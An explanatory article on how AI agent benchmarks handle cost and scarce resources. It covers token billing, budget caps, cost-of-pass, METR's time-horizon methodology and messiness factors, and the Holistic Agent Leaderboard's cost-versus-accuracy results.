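# Scarce Resources and the Evaluation of Autonomous AI Agents

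## Limits, costs and scarce resources in agent tests

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps. It calls a tool, such as a command line or a web browser, reads the result, and chooses what to do next. Researchers and companies test agents on collections of tasks, called benchmarks, in software engineering, customer service, scientific research and other fields. They usually report the share of tasks that an agent completes. Agents also use money, time and computation, and a smaller body of work measures what they achieve with these resources. The two kinds of test can rank the same agents differently, because an agent that completes most tasks when its resources are not limited may complete few under a tight limit.

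Evaluators still normally measure only whether an agent succeeds. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026), a paper on choosing between small and large models for agent work, cites a survey by Yehudai and colleagues that found evaluators rarely measure cost-efficiency under realistic conditions.

### Where an agent's costs arise

In a working agent, the language model runs inside a harness (also called a scaffold), the software that gives the model its tools, manages the text it sees, and ends the run. For *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) built a very simple harness for program repair. A repair loop sends the model a faulty program and receives one complete candidate program per turn. An evaluator runs the candidate against hidden tests, with a 20-second limit, and returns the number it passed. A budget controller keeps a ledger and blocks the next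 call to the model if it could push the total over a cap.

The ledger counts tokens, the units of text (typically a short word or a piece of a longer one) in which a model reads and writes and in which providers bill. For the computation a model does while working on a task, which engineers call inference, the bill is easy to write down. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives it as

cost = p_in × x + p_out × y

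where x and y are the numbers of input and output tokens and p_in and p_out are their prices. Agents get expensive because x piles up. A harness typically sends the model the whole history of the run again at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to that history, a ten-step run bills 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 tokens for a history that is only 10,000 tokens long. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, which softens the effect. Even so, Bai and colleagues, whom Nabi and colleagues cite, found that a coding task for an agent uses roughly a thousand times as many tokens as a conversational exchange about code, and that repeated runs of one task can differ thirtyfold.

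Inference is often the easiest cost to see, but it can be a small part of the total. Some tools charge a fee per call. In research tasks, experiments may be the largest expense. An agent that tunes the training of another model may spend little on its own tokens and a great deal on the processors that run the training. Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues in *Metrics of Agent Ability* (2026) that a measure of spending should ideally include all of these costs. Delays matter too, and an average hides the longest ones, so *AI Agent Systems* recommends the 95th percentile of completion times alongside the median.

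Checking an agent's work also costs money. For GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues modelled a worker who lets the model try once, reviews the result, and redoes the job if it falls short. The expected cost is c + r + (1 − w)h, where c is the cost of the model's attempt, r is the cost of the review, w is the probability that the output is good enough, and h is the cost of the human doing the job. In an invented example, an attempt costs $1, a review $30, and the human's own work $200, and the model succeeds 60% of the time. The total is 1 + 30 + 0.4 × 200 = $111, so making the model free would save only $1.

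### Four ways to treat a resource

Evaluators can set any resource limits so high that they seldom matter. METR does roughly this when it estimates an agent's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the agent completes half the time. It gave the models enough tokens for their success rates to level off.

A second option is to run the same test and report the cost beside the score. This takes little extra effort and reveals agents that score alike at very different costs. But Nabi and colleagues point out that a single run produces both the spending and the outcome, so the table can't show why a low-cost run failed. The agent might have failed on any budget, or the harness might have stopped it a minute before it reached the answer.

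Evaluators can also enforce a run limit, a cap on tokens, money, steps or time at which the harness stops the agent. SWE-agent, a harness for software tasks, has a dollar budget for each task and submits the edits made so far if a run exceeds it.

Test designers can also put the scarcity inside the task. An in-task resource is a consumable, such as a shop's cash or a fixed number of queries, that the agent must use wisely to succeed. In *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), actions have prices, and the same task can call for different tools depending on the quality of the evidence and the money left.

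A run limit alone does not test thrift, as an experiment by Nabi and colleagues shows. They had one open model repair 136 faulty programs, four times each. With only an invisible safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, the model solved 73.5% of them and used 10,088 tokens per run. With a cap of 1,532 tokens, it solved 53.5% and used 630 tokens per run. Tokens per solved task fell about twelvefold, from 13,720 to 1,179, even though the model had not been told about the cap.

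The model was not told about the budget and so could not adjust to it, which means the saving came from the harness. A quarter of the uncapped runs, 136 of 544, continued until they hit the safety ceiling, and those runs must account for nearly all the tokens in the average. The cap stopped them early, but it also stopped some runs that were on their way to a solution, which is why the success rate fell by 20 percentage points. A comparison based only on tokens per solved task would have made the capped agent look much more efficient, even though it was the same agent.

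*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason. If every task has its own allowance, a model can use the full allowance every time, because tokens saved on one task can't be used on the next. There is therefore no decision about allocation to test. The benchmark instead puts six problems of mixed difficulty on a single budget, set at either 20% or 80% of what the same model uses on such a set without a limit. The harness still enforces the limit as a cap, but sharing it across problems makes it an in-task resource.

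To judge the results, Wang and colleagues first ran each problem alone at several budget levels. From those success rates they calculated the best possible division of the shared budget, which they call an oracle. Across 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and setting (with or without tools), the oracle beat the model's actual score in 71 and tied in the other. That number is less damning than it looks, since the oracle has hindsight and no agent that meets the problems fresh could match it. A humbler comparison is probably more telling. With the looser budget and no tools, splitting the budget into six equal parts would have beaten three of the six models. (This calculation has some hindsight in it as well: it credits a problem if any recorded attempt succeeded within its share.)

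When a model on a tight budget missed a problem that the oracle had selected, it had usually spent the whole budget on other problems. On looser budgets, it more often stopped after partial progress. General ability did not predict how well a model would allocate its budget. Models within two points of each other on a composite of more than fifty benchmarks differed by up to 60.6 percentage points in the share of the oracle's score that they failed to achieve. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) also concludes that reasoning models fail to ration their computation across questions.

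The idea that good reasoning includes knowing when to stop is much older than language models. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon proposed replacing the perfectly informed maximiser of economic theory with an agent whose behaviour fits the information and computing capacity it has, an approach he later named bounded rationality. When gathering information takes resources, the agent must also decide how far to search, and Simon's agents often stop at the first option that is good enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reproduces an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. To comply fully with the classical theory, a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the point into a rule for computer programs.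 In the version given in *Learning to select computations* (2017), the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the eventual decision minus the cost of computing, and the program should continue only while some computation has positive value, then act. In *Selecting Computations* (2014), Hay, Russell and colleagues note that a program which looks only one computation ahead tends to stop too early, because it often takes several computations to change a decision. Calculating exactly which computations to run doesn't solve the problem, because, as Russell and Subramanian observe in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), this is often harder than the original problem. They propose instead to judge the whole program by how well it performs on the machine it has.

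### Score curves

Cunningham starts from a function s(x), the score an agent reaches if it spends x. The score might be the speed-up an agent achieves on one optimisation problem or the share of tasks it solves in a benchmark, and x might be measured in dollars, tokens or hours. Humans have score curves too, which can be compared with an agent's. METR's expenditure horizon, for instance, is the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a human with the same budget.

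An evaluator can measure how an agent's score changes with its budget by following one long run and noting the score at several points, or by starting separate runs with different limits. The two methods agree only if the agent's behaviour does not depend on how much it expects to have. People's behaviour does depend on this, since someone with a week plans differently from someone with a day. Cunningham thinks agents and humans should ideally both know their budget, but says nobody is sure how much it matters in practice.

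In an invented example with two points per curve, every agent gets one attempt at each of 50 tasks.

| Agent | Score at $1 a task | Score at $50 a task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 65% |
| B | 30% | 90% |

If the buyer has $100, A solves about 30 tasks at $1 a task and B solves about 15. B's stronger setting doesn't help, because it costs $50 an attempt, and B would solve fewer than two tasks in the two attempts that $100 pays for. If the buyer has $2,500, enough to spend $50 on every task, B solves 45 and A about 32, so the larger budget reverses the ranking.

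If a buyer starts with a $1 attempt on every task and upgrades tasks one at a time, at random, to a $50 attempt, each upgrade costs $49 and adds an average of 0.05 solved tasks for A and 0.6 for B. B starts 15 tasks behind and gains 0.55 per upgrade, so it needs 28 upgrades to overtake A, which brings the total bill to about $1,400. A leaderboard that tested both agents at $50 per task would rank them correctly only for buyers with budgets above that figure.

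Several common metrics are different ways of reading such curves.

The usual measure compares agents' scores at a fixed amount of spending. This works well if the scores level off early as spending rises. Agent A's score does, and it hardly matters whether its reported score is 60% or 65%. Agent B's result depends heavily on the amount chosen.

Another practice is to report the score at the plateau, where further spending adds almost nothing. This avoids choosing an arbitrary amount, but it works only if the curve has a plateau. Cunningham quotes Kapoor and colleagues on AlphaCode, a program-writing system whose accuracy rose from close to 0% on the first try to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. For a curve that climbs like that, it is better to report the slope, such as the points gained for each tenfold increase in spending. A plateau can also result more from the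 harness than from the model. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that explicitly chooses which piece of work is worth doing next. In tests with three frontier models on four benchmarks, it kept improving over ranges of spending where the results of controlling the same models more directly often levelled off. A flat curve is therefore some evidence that more money won't help the agent tested, but weaker evidence about the model inside it.

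The curve also shows the least spending needed to reach a fixed score. In the example, A reaches 60% for $1, and B needs more than that. Reaching 90% takes at most $50 with B, while A never reaches it, judging by these two points. Researchers often use this measure to track how fast a given level of performance gets cheaper. It doesn't measure progress to levels that no agent could reach before.

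All three leave open how much a higher score is worth. If the buyer can put a value on it, the natural measure is utility net of cost. In the simplest case, each solved task is worth v dollars, and the agent's value per task is the maximum over x of v × s(x) − x. A at $1 yields 0.6v − 1 and B at $50 yields 0.9v − 50, so B is the better buy once v exceeds 49 / 0.3, or about $163. Cunningham also expresses the result as an adjusted score, the score at zero cost that would be just as good for the buyer. For tasks worth $500 each, the adjusted score is 0.9 − 50/500 = 80% for B and just under 60% for A.

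The straight-line formula assumes that every percentage point has the same value, but often it doesn't. Going from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, because a buyer who can rely on the agent completely no longer has to check it. For such a buyer, B's expensive setting would be the better choice at lower task values than the formula gives.

### The Pareto frontier and cost-of-pass

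Buyers who cannot name a value for v can still rule out any option that is not on the Pareto frontier. An option is on the frontier if no other option is better on cost or accuracy without being worse on the other. Of the four options in the table, B at $1 is ruled out because A scores higher at that price, and A at $50 is ruled out because B scores higher at that price. That leaves A at $1 and B at $50, and the frontier does not rank one above the other.

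In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) combine cost and success rate into one number. If each attempt at a problem costs C on average and succeeds with probability R, and attempts are independent, then the first success takes 1/R attempts on average, so the expected cost of a correct answer is C/R. If a model cannot solve a problem, R is zero and the cost is infinite, so they add a human expert as a fallback and use the cheapest option for each problem.

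Applied to the table, the formula gives $1.67 for A at $1, $3.33 for B at $1, $55.56 for B at $50 and $76.92 for A at $50. By this measure, A at $1 is easily the best option, and the buyer with $2,500 would seem to have no use for B.

The attempts are probably not independent. If every attempt by A had a fresh 60% chance on every task, A could solve all 50 tasks by retrying, for about $83 in total. But A solves only 65% of them when it has $50 to spend on each, which should be plenty for retries. More likely, A solves about 30 of the tasks nearly every time and the other 20 hardly ever, so retrying adds little on either group. Erol and colleagues handle this correctly by defining R separately for each problem. Dividing a benchmark's average cost by its average score gives the wrong figure when success rates vary between problems. For example, suppose an agent costs $1 per attempt and succeeds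 90% of the time on half the problems and 10% on the rest. Dividing the averages gives $2 per correct answer, but the true mean over problems is about $5.56.

Retrying also requires a way to recognise a correct answer, or nobody knows when to stop. This is easy for programs with a good set of tests, but elsewhere it can be the main difficulty. Brown and colleagues, whom Cunningham quotes, found that the fraction of problems solved by at least one attempt kept growing as they increased the number of attempts over four orders of magnitude. But without an automatic check, the common methods for picking the right attempt stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

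Erol and colleagues demonstrate the problem on their own metric, cost-of-pass. They had a small, cheap model pick random answers to GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of hard science questions. Its cost-of-pass was about $0.0002. The best of the ten genuine models scored $8.07, which includes the expert's fee wherever the expert was cheaper. A random guesser has a one-in-four chance on every question, so repeated guessing soon produces a correct answer at little cost, but a user without the answer key can't tell which guess is correct.

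The natural fix is to include the cost of checking in C. In the invented example, if a person must review every attempt and retries are independent, A at $1 remains cheaper per correct answer than B at $50 only while a review costs less than $97. Above that, reviewing A's extra failures costs more than its cheaper tokens save. Failures can also do damage. Erol and colleagues mention a customer-service agent that books the wrong flight. That loss belongs in the calculation, and a second attempt starts with the wrong flight already booked.

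Cost-of-pass is thus the right measure for a buyer whose attempts are independent, whose checks are cheap or included in the price, whose failures need no cleanup, and who can afford to keep trying until something works. The last condition is easy to overlook because C/R is an average. At a 30% success rate, a task takes 3.3 attempts on average, but about one task in 35 remains unsolved after ten. A company with thousands of tasks can ignore that, but an agent with a fixed amount of cash may run out of money on one of these tasks and never reach the next.

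## METR's time-horizon tasks, few of which involve a scarce resource

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of how much work an agent can do on its own. METR estimates it with generous token limits, and few of the tasks in its original suite involve any other resource that could run out. METR listed this as a limitation in its first time-horizon paper and also estimated how much worse agents do on tasks that resemble real work in this and other respects.

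### From human working times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest 66, a set called SWAA, are single steps that take a person a few seconds, such as guessing which of four files contains a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Most of the others are eight-hour research problems from RE-Bench.

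METR employees timed the SWAA tasks, and outside professionals with about five years' experience did most of the others. The length of a task is normally the geometric mean of the successful human times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. The researchers had to estimate the time for 21 HCAST tasks. Each agent attempted every task about eight times, and software scored each attempt as a success or failure.

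For each agent, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to these results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The fitted h and β are the values that best match the agent's record. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. β determines how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

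For OpenAI's model o3, h was about 110 minutes. The models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. At a factor of five, o3 would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 22 minutes and, since the curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, on 20% of tasks that take about nine hours.

A model that succeeds on 50% of tasks of a given length may solve some of them every time and fail others every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with its running measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length must separate the tasks it always solves from those it never solves.

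People read the horizon as a sign of readiness partly because employers think about work in hours and months, so an eight-hour horizon sounds like a working day. Kwa and colleagues encouraged this somewhat by extrapolating their trend to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because new employees typically finish learning the job and start to produce value after about that long. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely people have circulated the chart since, often suggesting that models may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

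In a later note for METR, Thomas Kwa warns that a horizon of X hours does not mean people can delegate tasks shorter than X hours, since some work is only worth automating at success rates of 98% or more. The human times also come from people who were new to the task. On four issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If that held generally, a maintainer would finish an eight-hour task in about half an hour to an hour and a half.

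### What METR counts as a limited resource

Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones. Software scores every task automatically, which rules out much work that needs judgement. No task involves other autonomous agents. Few tasks punish a single mistake heavily, and the environment typically changes only when the agent acts on it. The fifth difference, "lax resource constraints", is that no SWAA task and few HCAST tasks clearly require efficient use of a limited resource, although real work often does.

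For a later analysis they needed to label individual tasks as "resource limited", so they wrote a definition. The task must involve a resource that the agent can use up, and the definition then sets two conditions:

- Using this resource wisely matters more to success than using the default limits on time, tokens and cost wisely.
- The agent cannot easily replenish the resource during the task.

Their examples are a fixed number of queries to a program that checks answers, and a permanent count of guesses that lowers the score.

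Every run has a cap on tokens and time, so a definition that counted those caps would label every task resource limited. The comparison with default limits avoids this, but it also makes the label depend on how generous the evaluator is. Suppose a task allows ten queries to a checker. If the agent has millions of tokens, it mainly has to ration the queries, and the task is resource limited. If the evaluator cuts the allowance to a few thousand tokens, tokens may become the tighter constraint. The task would then lose the label, even though the agent has less to work with.

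The condition about replenishment also excludes some real scarcity. A shop's cash falls when the owner buys stock and rises again when the stock sells, so a task about running a shop might not qualify even if the agent could go bankrupt.

METR tries to keep the default limits from deciding the result. All the models that Kwa and colleagues plotted did better with more tokens, but most stopped improving at far fewer tokens than they were allowed. METR describes a similar policy in later evaluations, where it ran the agent six times on each task under a token and time limit, then checked whether the agent had enough tokens. If a run ends for lack of tokens, the failure may be due to the test rather than the agent.

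Loose limits make sense for an organisation that studies dangerous capabilities. If a model can do something harmful with ten million tokens, a test that stops it at one million gives false reassurance. They make less sense for a buyer with a fixed budget, because they let an agent succeed even if it wastes resources.

When Kwa and colleagues read the transcripts, they found agents guessing when they could have checked. In one task, the instructions mentioned a local file that documented a programming interface, but the agents typically guessed how the interface worked and opened the file only after an error. In another, they had to read a file in an unknown text encoding. Even the best models tried one encoding after another, and the researchers never saw an agent run the standard command that would have identified it. A few wrong guesses do little harm when an agent has plenty of tokens,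 but if the task allowed only three attempts to open the file, the same habit could make the agent fail.

General progress had already removed some of this waste. In a sample of 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4, the researchers attributed 12 to repeating an action that had already failed. They found only two such cases in 32 failed runs by the later model o1. The most common failure for o1, in 16 of the 32 runs, was giving up early or submitting an answer without checking it properly. Neither a tighter nor a looser token limit would have made much difference to those runs.

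The human contractors had more reason to save time than the agents did. METR paid them bonuses for success and for finishing faster than others, so a contractor who was stuck could often earn more by guessing or moving on to another task. When Kwa and colleagues calculated the contractors' time horizon the same way they did for the agents, it was only about 1.5 hours, although METR was willing to pay for up to eight hours per task. They consider this figure artificially low, in large part because of the payment scheme. A tight budget can similarly make an agent seem less capable than it is if the agent responds by giving up on tasks it could have finished.

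### The messiness analysis

Kwa and colleagues defined 16 "messiness" factors to see how much the tasks' differences from real work matter. Two contractors and a researcher marked which factors applied to each HCAST and RE-Bench task, and a task's messiness score is the number that apply. One factor is "resource limited." Others include a changing environment, mistakes that permanently lower the achievable score, no provided way to check an answer, and the need for real-time coordination.

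The mean score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. The researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

METR then compared agents' success rate on each HCAST task with the rate expected from the task's length alone. Each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8.1 percentage points lower. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length had left unexplained (R² = 0.25).

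The researchers used a straight line only to give a rough idea of the size of the effect, and it can't extend to the messiest work. On that line, going from a messiness score of 3.2 to 9 would lower an agent's success rate by 47 percentage points. Going to 15 would lower it by 96 points, but few agents have a success rate that high to begin with.

The 8.1-point figure doesn't estimate the effect of scarcity alone, because the analysis adds up the factors and gives each the same weight. Scarcity by itself might lower performance by 30 points or not at all, and the overall slope could be the same. Estimating its effect separately would require a reasonable number of resource-limited tasks, and there were few.

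Even with more such tasks, the effect of scarcity would be hard to isolate, because other factors tend to accompany it. Suppose an agent has 20 queries to find out how an unfamiliar program behaves. The task is resource limited, it requires information seeking, and the agent can't reset it, because used queries can't be recovered. If a weak human would probably waste several queries early on, the task also counts as allowing irreversible mistakes. The task therefore scores three or four points. At the average rate per point, that corresponds to a success rate 24 to 32 percentage points lower. But an agent that failed might just be bad at working out how programs behave.

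The choice of factors probably also exaggerates the effect. Kwa and colleagues picked properties that they expected to make tasks harder and to matter for agents, and they did so just after watching the agents of the time struggle. They therefore describe the factors as "at least somewhat adversarially selected against current models". They expect adjustments based on these factors to work less well for models released much earlier or later, which would include those of late 2026.

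In one small experiment, o1 did better on a task after researchers made it messier, contrary to intuition. The task was to find a fact in a folder of documents, and the researchers made it messier by giving the files and folders meaningless names and saying less about where to look. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24. Since o1's horizon was about 39 minutes, the logistic curve implies a success rate above 50% on the original task and below 50% on the messier one. Instead, o1 succeeded 34% of the time on the original and 50% on the messier version.

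The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", but the document was called the "ARA report". o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. With vaguer instructions, it searched more widely and found the document more often. A change that doubles the work for people can therefore make a task easier for an agent, but this is only one task, and the change happened to remove a misleading clue, so the result doesn't show that mess generally helps agents.

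*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* describes a broader attempt to find simple properties that explain which METR tasks agents are good at. It reports little or no support for any of the hypotheses, which the author attributes mostly to limitations of the method and the dataset. Whether scarcity is one of these properties therefore remains an open question.

### Two tasks with costly probes

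The most direct evidence about scarcity in METR's first paper comes from two tasks called blackbox and symbolic regression. In both, the agent must work out a hidden function, and each attempt to learn about it uses up a scarce resource. Kwa and colleagues report that, among tasks that take people a similar amount of time, these are two of the hardest for agents.

An invented example shows why it matters that probes are scarce. Suppose the hidden function is 3x + 2, and the agent tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 2 and 5. If the function is known to be a straight line, these two points are enough. If it might also be a parabola, the agent needs another probe. Any parabola through those two points differs from the line by c × x × (x − 1) for some number c. The difference is 2c at x = 2 and 90c at x = 10, so if the outputs contain small errors, the probe at 10 is much more likely to reveal a slight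 curve. An agent with unlimited probes could try a thousand inputs without choosing them carefully, but an agent with three has to choose each input carefully, and a probe used to confirm a guess is no longer available for finding a better one.

METR presents the two tasks as examples of agents struggling without clear feedback. Scarcity is hard to separate from that explanation, because in these tasks the feedback comes from probes, and getting it uses up a scarce resource. The agents may also have chosen their probes well and then failed to deduce the function.

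Further runs could distinguish these explanations. An evaluator could remove the limit on probes. If the agents still failed, the limit was not the main obstacle. If they succeeded, the evaluator could restore the limit and give them the results of probes that an expert had chosen. Success then would mean that the agents had been choosing their probes badly. Without such a comparison, the two tasks are a reason to suspect that agents do poorly when information is scarce, but a buyer can't use them to estimate how much this shortens the time horizon.

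### Growth rate and level

Kwa and colleagues also found that success rates on tasks that take people less than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025, on both the messier and the cleaner tasks. They found no sign that progress on the messier tasks was levelling off.

This is the best support in METR's data for the view that general progress will solve the problem. If messiness shortens every agent's horizon by the same factor, the horizon on messy work grows just as fast and reaches any given length somewhat later. Kwa and colleagues calculate that, starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and doubling every 218 days, models would reach a one-month horizon after eight doublings, or about 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, it would take one more doubling, or another 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would take another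 4.8 years. An error in the growth rate therefore affects a long-range forecast far more than an error in the current horizon.

The parallel trends support this argument for messiness as a whole. They are much weaker evidence about scarcity, because the few resource-limited tasks could have lagged well behind without visibly changing the average. Equal gains in percentage points also don't always mean equal gains in horizon. Suppose success rose from 10% to 50% on messy tasks and from 30% to 70% on clean ones. With the slope assumed above for o3, the horizon would have grown about thirteenfold on the messy tasks and sevenfold on the clean ones. With other starting points, the horizon could have grown less on the messy tasks than on the clean ones.

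Outside analysts have also found the growth rate more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when failed human attempts were accounted for, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger contractors took the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

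Equal numbers of doublings don't always represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take about two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Since horizons have kept doubling far beyond 30 minutes, recent progress may be more impressive than the number of doublings suggests.

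Someone deciding whether to rely on an agent now needs to know its current time horizon, which METR doesn't claim to know precisely. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's at four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from one hour and 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In his note for METR, Kwa says he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and he regards the long-run slope of the trend as the important result. Time horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. METR found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen.

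*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the METR trend with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the trend implies horizons 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because the METR figures were extrapolated from other benchmark scores, not measured. Naam's claim about growth is more troubling for the reassuring argument. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation implied. If that continued, horizons on real work would fall further behind the benchmark instead of catching up. But four months is a short period, and scarce resources are only one of many ways in which a company's work differs from METR's tasks.

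### The longer tasks of 2026

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revision of its suite that added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, for a total of 228 (METR, 2026). The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of these 31 and used estimates for the rest. All the added tasks came from HCAST, where few of the original tasks had involved a scarce resource, and METR did not list resource limits among the changes in its announcement.

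The new suite changed some results considerably. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the changes in horizons mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs, and less to new evaluation software. If a different selection from the same collection can raise a model's horizon by half, a suite with many resource-limited tasks could plausibly produce different horizons too.

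By May 2026, even this suite was too easy for the strongest models, and METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published its next update on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, and METR has added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

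The update also includes tasks that are hard to score automatically, which brings it closer to the messy work of real jobs. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Evidently, models can keep improving on checkable tasks and still fail at work that requires judgement.

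None of these results shows what resource limits the new tasks have, and neither a task's length nor its open-endedness is a good guide. A week-long programming task may let the agent run its tests as often as it likes, while a five-minute puzzle may allow three guesses. An agent can also do badly at an open-ended task, such as designing an evaluation, with an unlimited budget. The update is therefore good evidence of progress on checkable tasks, but weak evidence of how long a task agents could handle if they had to ration money or queries.

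Rapid progress is a reason to worry less about the difference. On the January suite, horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, an agent whose horizon is ten times shorter under scarcity is only about 14 months behind. This assumes that horizons under scarcity grow as fast as METR's, which nobody can check until someone measures them separately. The calculation is also little help to a company that wants to give an agent a fixed budget today. If scarcity shortened horizons tenfold, an agent with a ten-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a one-hour horizon on that company's work.

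## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records cost beside accuracy

METR gives its agents plenty of tokens and doesn't include their cost in the time horizon. Researchers at Princeton University also let agents spend fairly freely, but their Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) lists what each agent spent next to its score. HAL followed a 2024 paper in which the researchers argued that ranking agents by accuracy alone can't identify the better-designed ones, because developers can raise accuracy by spending more.

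### Buying accuracy by retrying

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) re-ran three agents with high reported scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, each with a few example tests. All three agents run the model's program on these tests. If it fails, LDB tries to debug it, Reflexion has the model consider what went wrong before writing another, and LATS explores alternative ways of writing it.

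The researchers compared these agents with three much simpler ones:

- Retry calls the same model up to five times, until a program passes the example tests.
- Warming does the same but gradually raises the temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more random.
- Escalation starts with a small, cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

Warming solved 93.2% of the problems for a total of $2.45, and retry solved 92.0% for $2.51. None of the elaborate agents was significantly more accurate than warming. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more, at more than $120. Escalation solved 85.0% for $0.27.

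Retrying works because a model's answers vary. Suppose a model solves a problem on 40% of its attempts, and the tests reliably catch wrong programs. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.6^k, which is about 92% for five attempts. Since the agent stops at its first success, it makes 2.3 attempts on average. The developer has raised the score from 40% to 92% for 2.3 times the price, without improving the model. Real attempts aren't fully independent, and many tasks have no such tests. But even without tests, a developer can often gain some accuracy by running the model several times and taking a majority vote.

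A ranking by accuracy alone therefore rewards whoever spends the most. Kapoor and colleagues think this should bother even researchers who don't care about money. Papers had credited planning, reflection and debugging with gains in accuracy without checking whether plain retrying would have done as well, and on HumanEval that question remained open. The researchers acknowledge that the result may not carry over to harder work. HumanEval suits retrying unusually well because its problems are short and come with tests.

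Developers who measure cost can also try to reduce it. On HotPotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the researchers searched for prompts that were accurate and short. They cut the cost per question by 53% for one model and 41% for another, with similar accuracy. An agent had to answer about 1,350 questions before the savings covered the cost of the search.

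### How HAL works

By 2025 there were many agent benchmarks but few fair comparisons. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) chose nine benchmarks and found that only two had ever had results for four or more of their chosen models in the same harness. They wrote test software that can run any agent on any of the nine benchmarks, spread the runs over hundreds of virtual machines, and log the tokens in every model call.

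They then made 21,730 runs with nine models, for about $40,000, or a little under $2 a run. The benchmarks cover coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. The researchers varied the harness as well as the model. They ran three benchmarks in a general-purpose harness, for example, to see what a specialised one adds. Input token prices ranged from $0.10 per million for Gemini 2.0 Flash to $15 per million for Claude Opus 4.1.

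Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites, shows how much the harness matters. These are five of the 22 results on HAL's page *Online Mind2Web*:

| Harness and model | Accuracy | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SeeAct, GPT-5 | 42.33% | $171.07 |
| Browser-Use, Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.00% | $1,577.26 |
| Browser-Use, GPT-5 | 32.00% | $736.31 |
| SeeAct, o4-mini (low effort) | 31.67% | $162.36 |
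| Browser-Use, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.00% | $8.83 |

Claude Sonnet 4 cost nine times as much as GPT-5 in SeeAct and solved seven fewer tasks. GPT-5 cost four times as much in Browser-Use as in SeeAct and solved 31 fewer tasks. A buyer therefore can't estimate an agent's cost well from its model alone.

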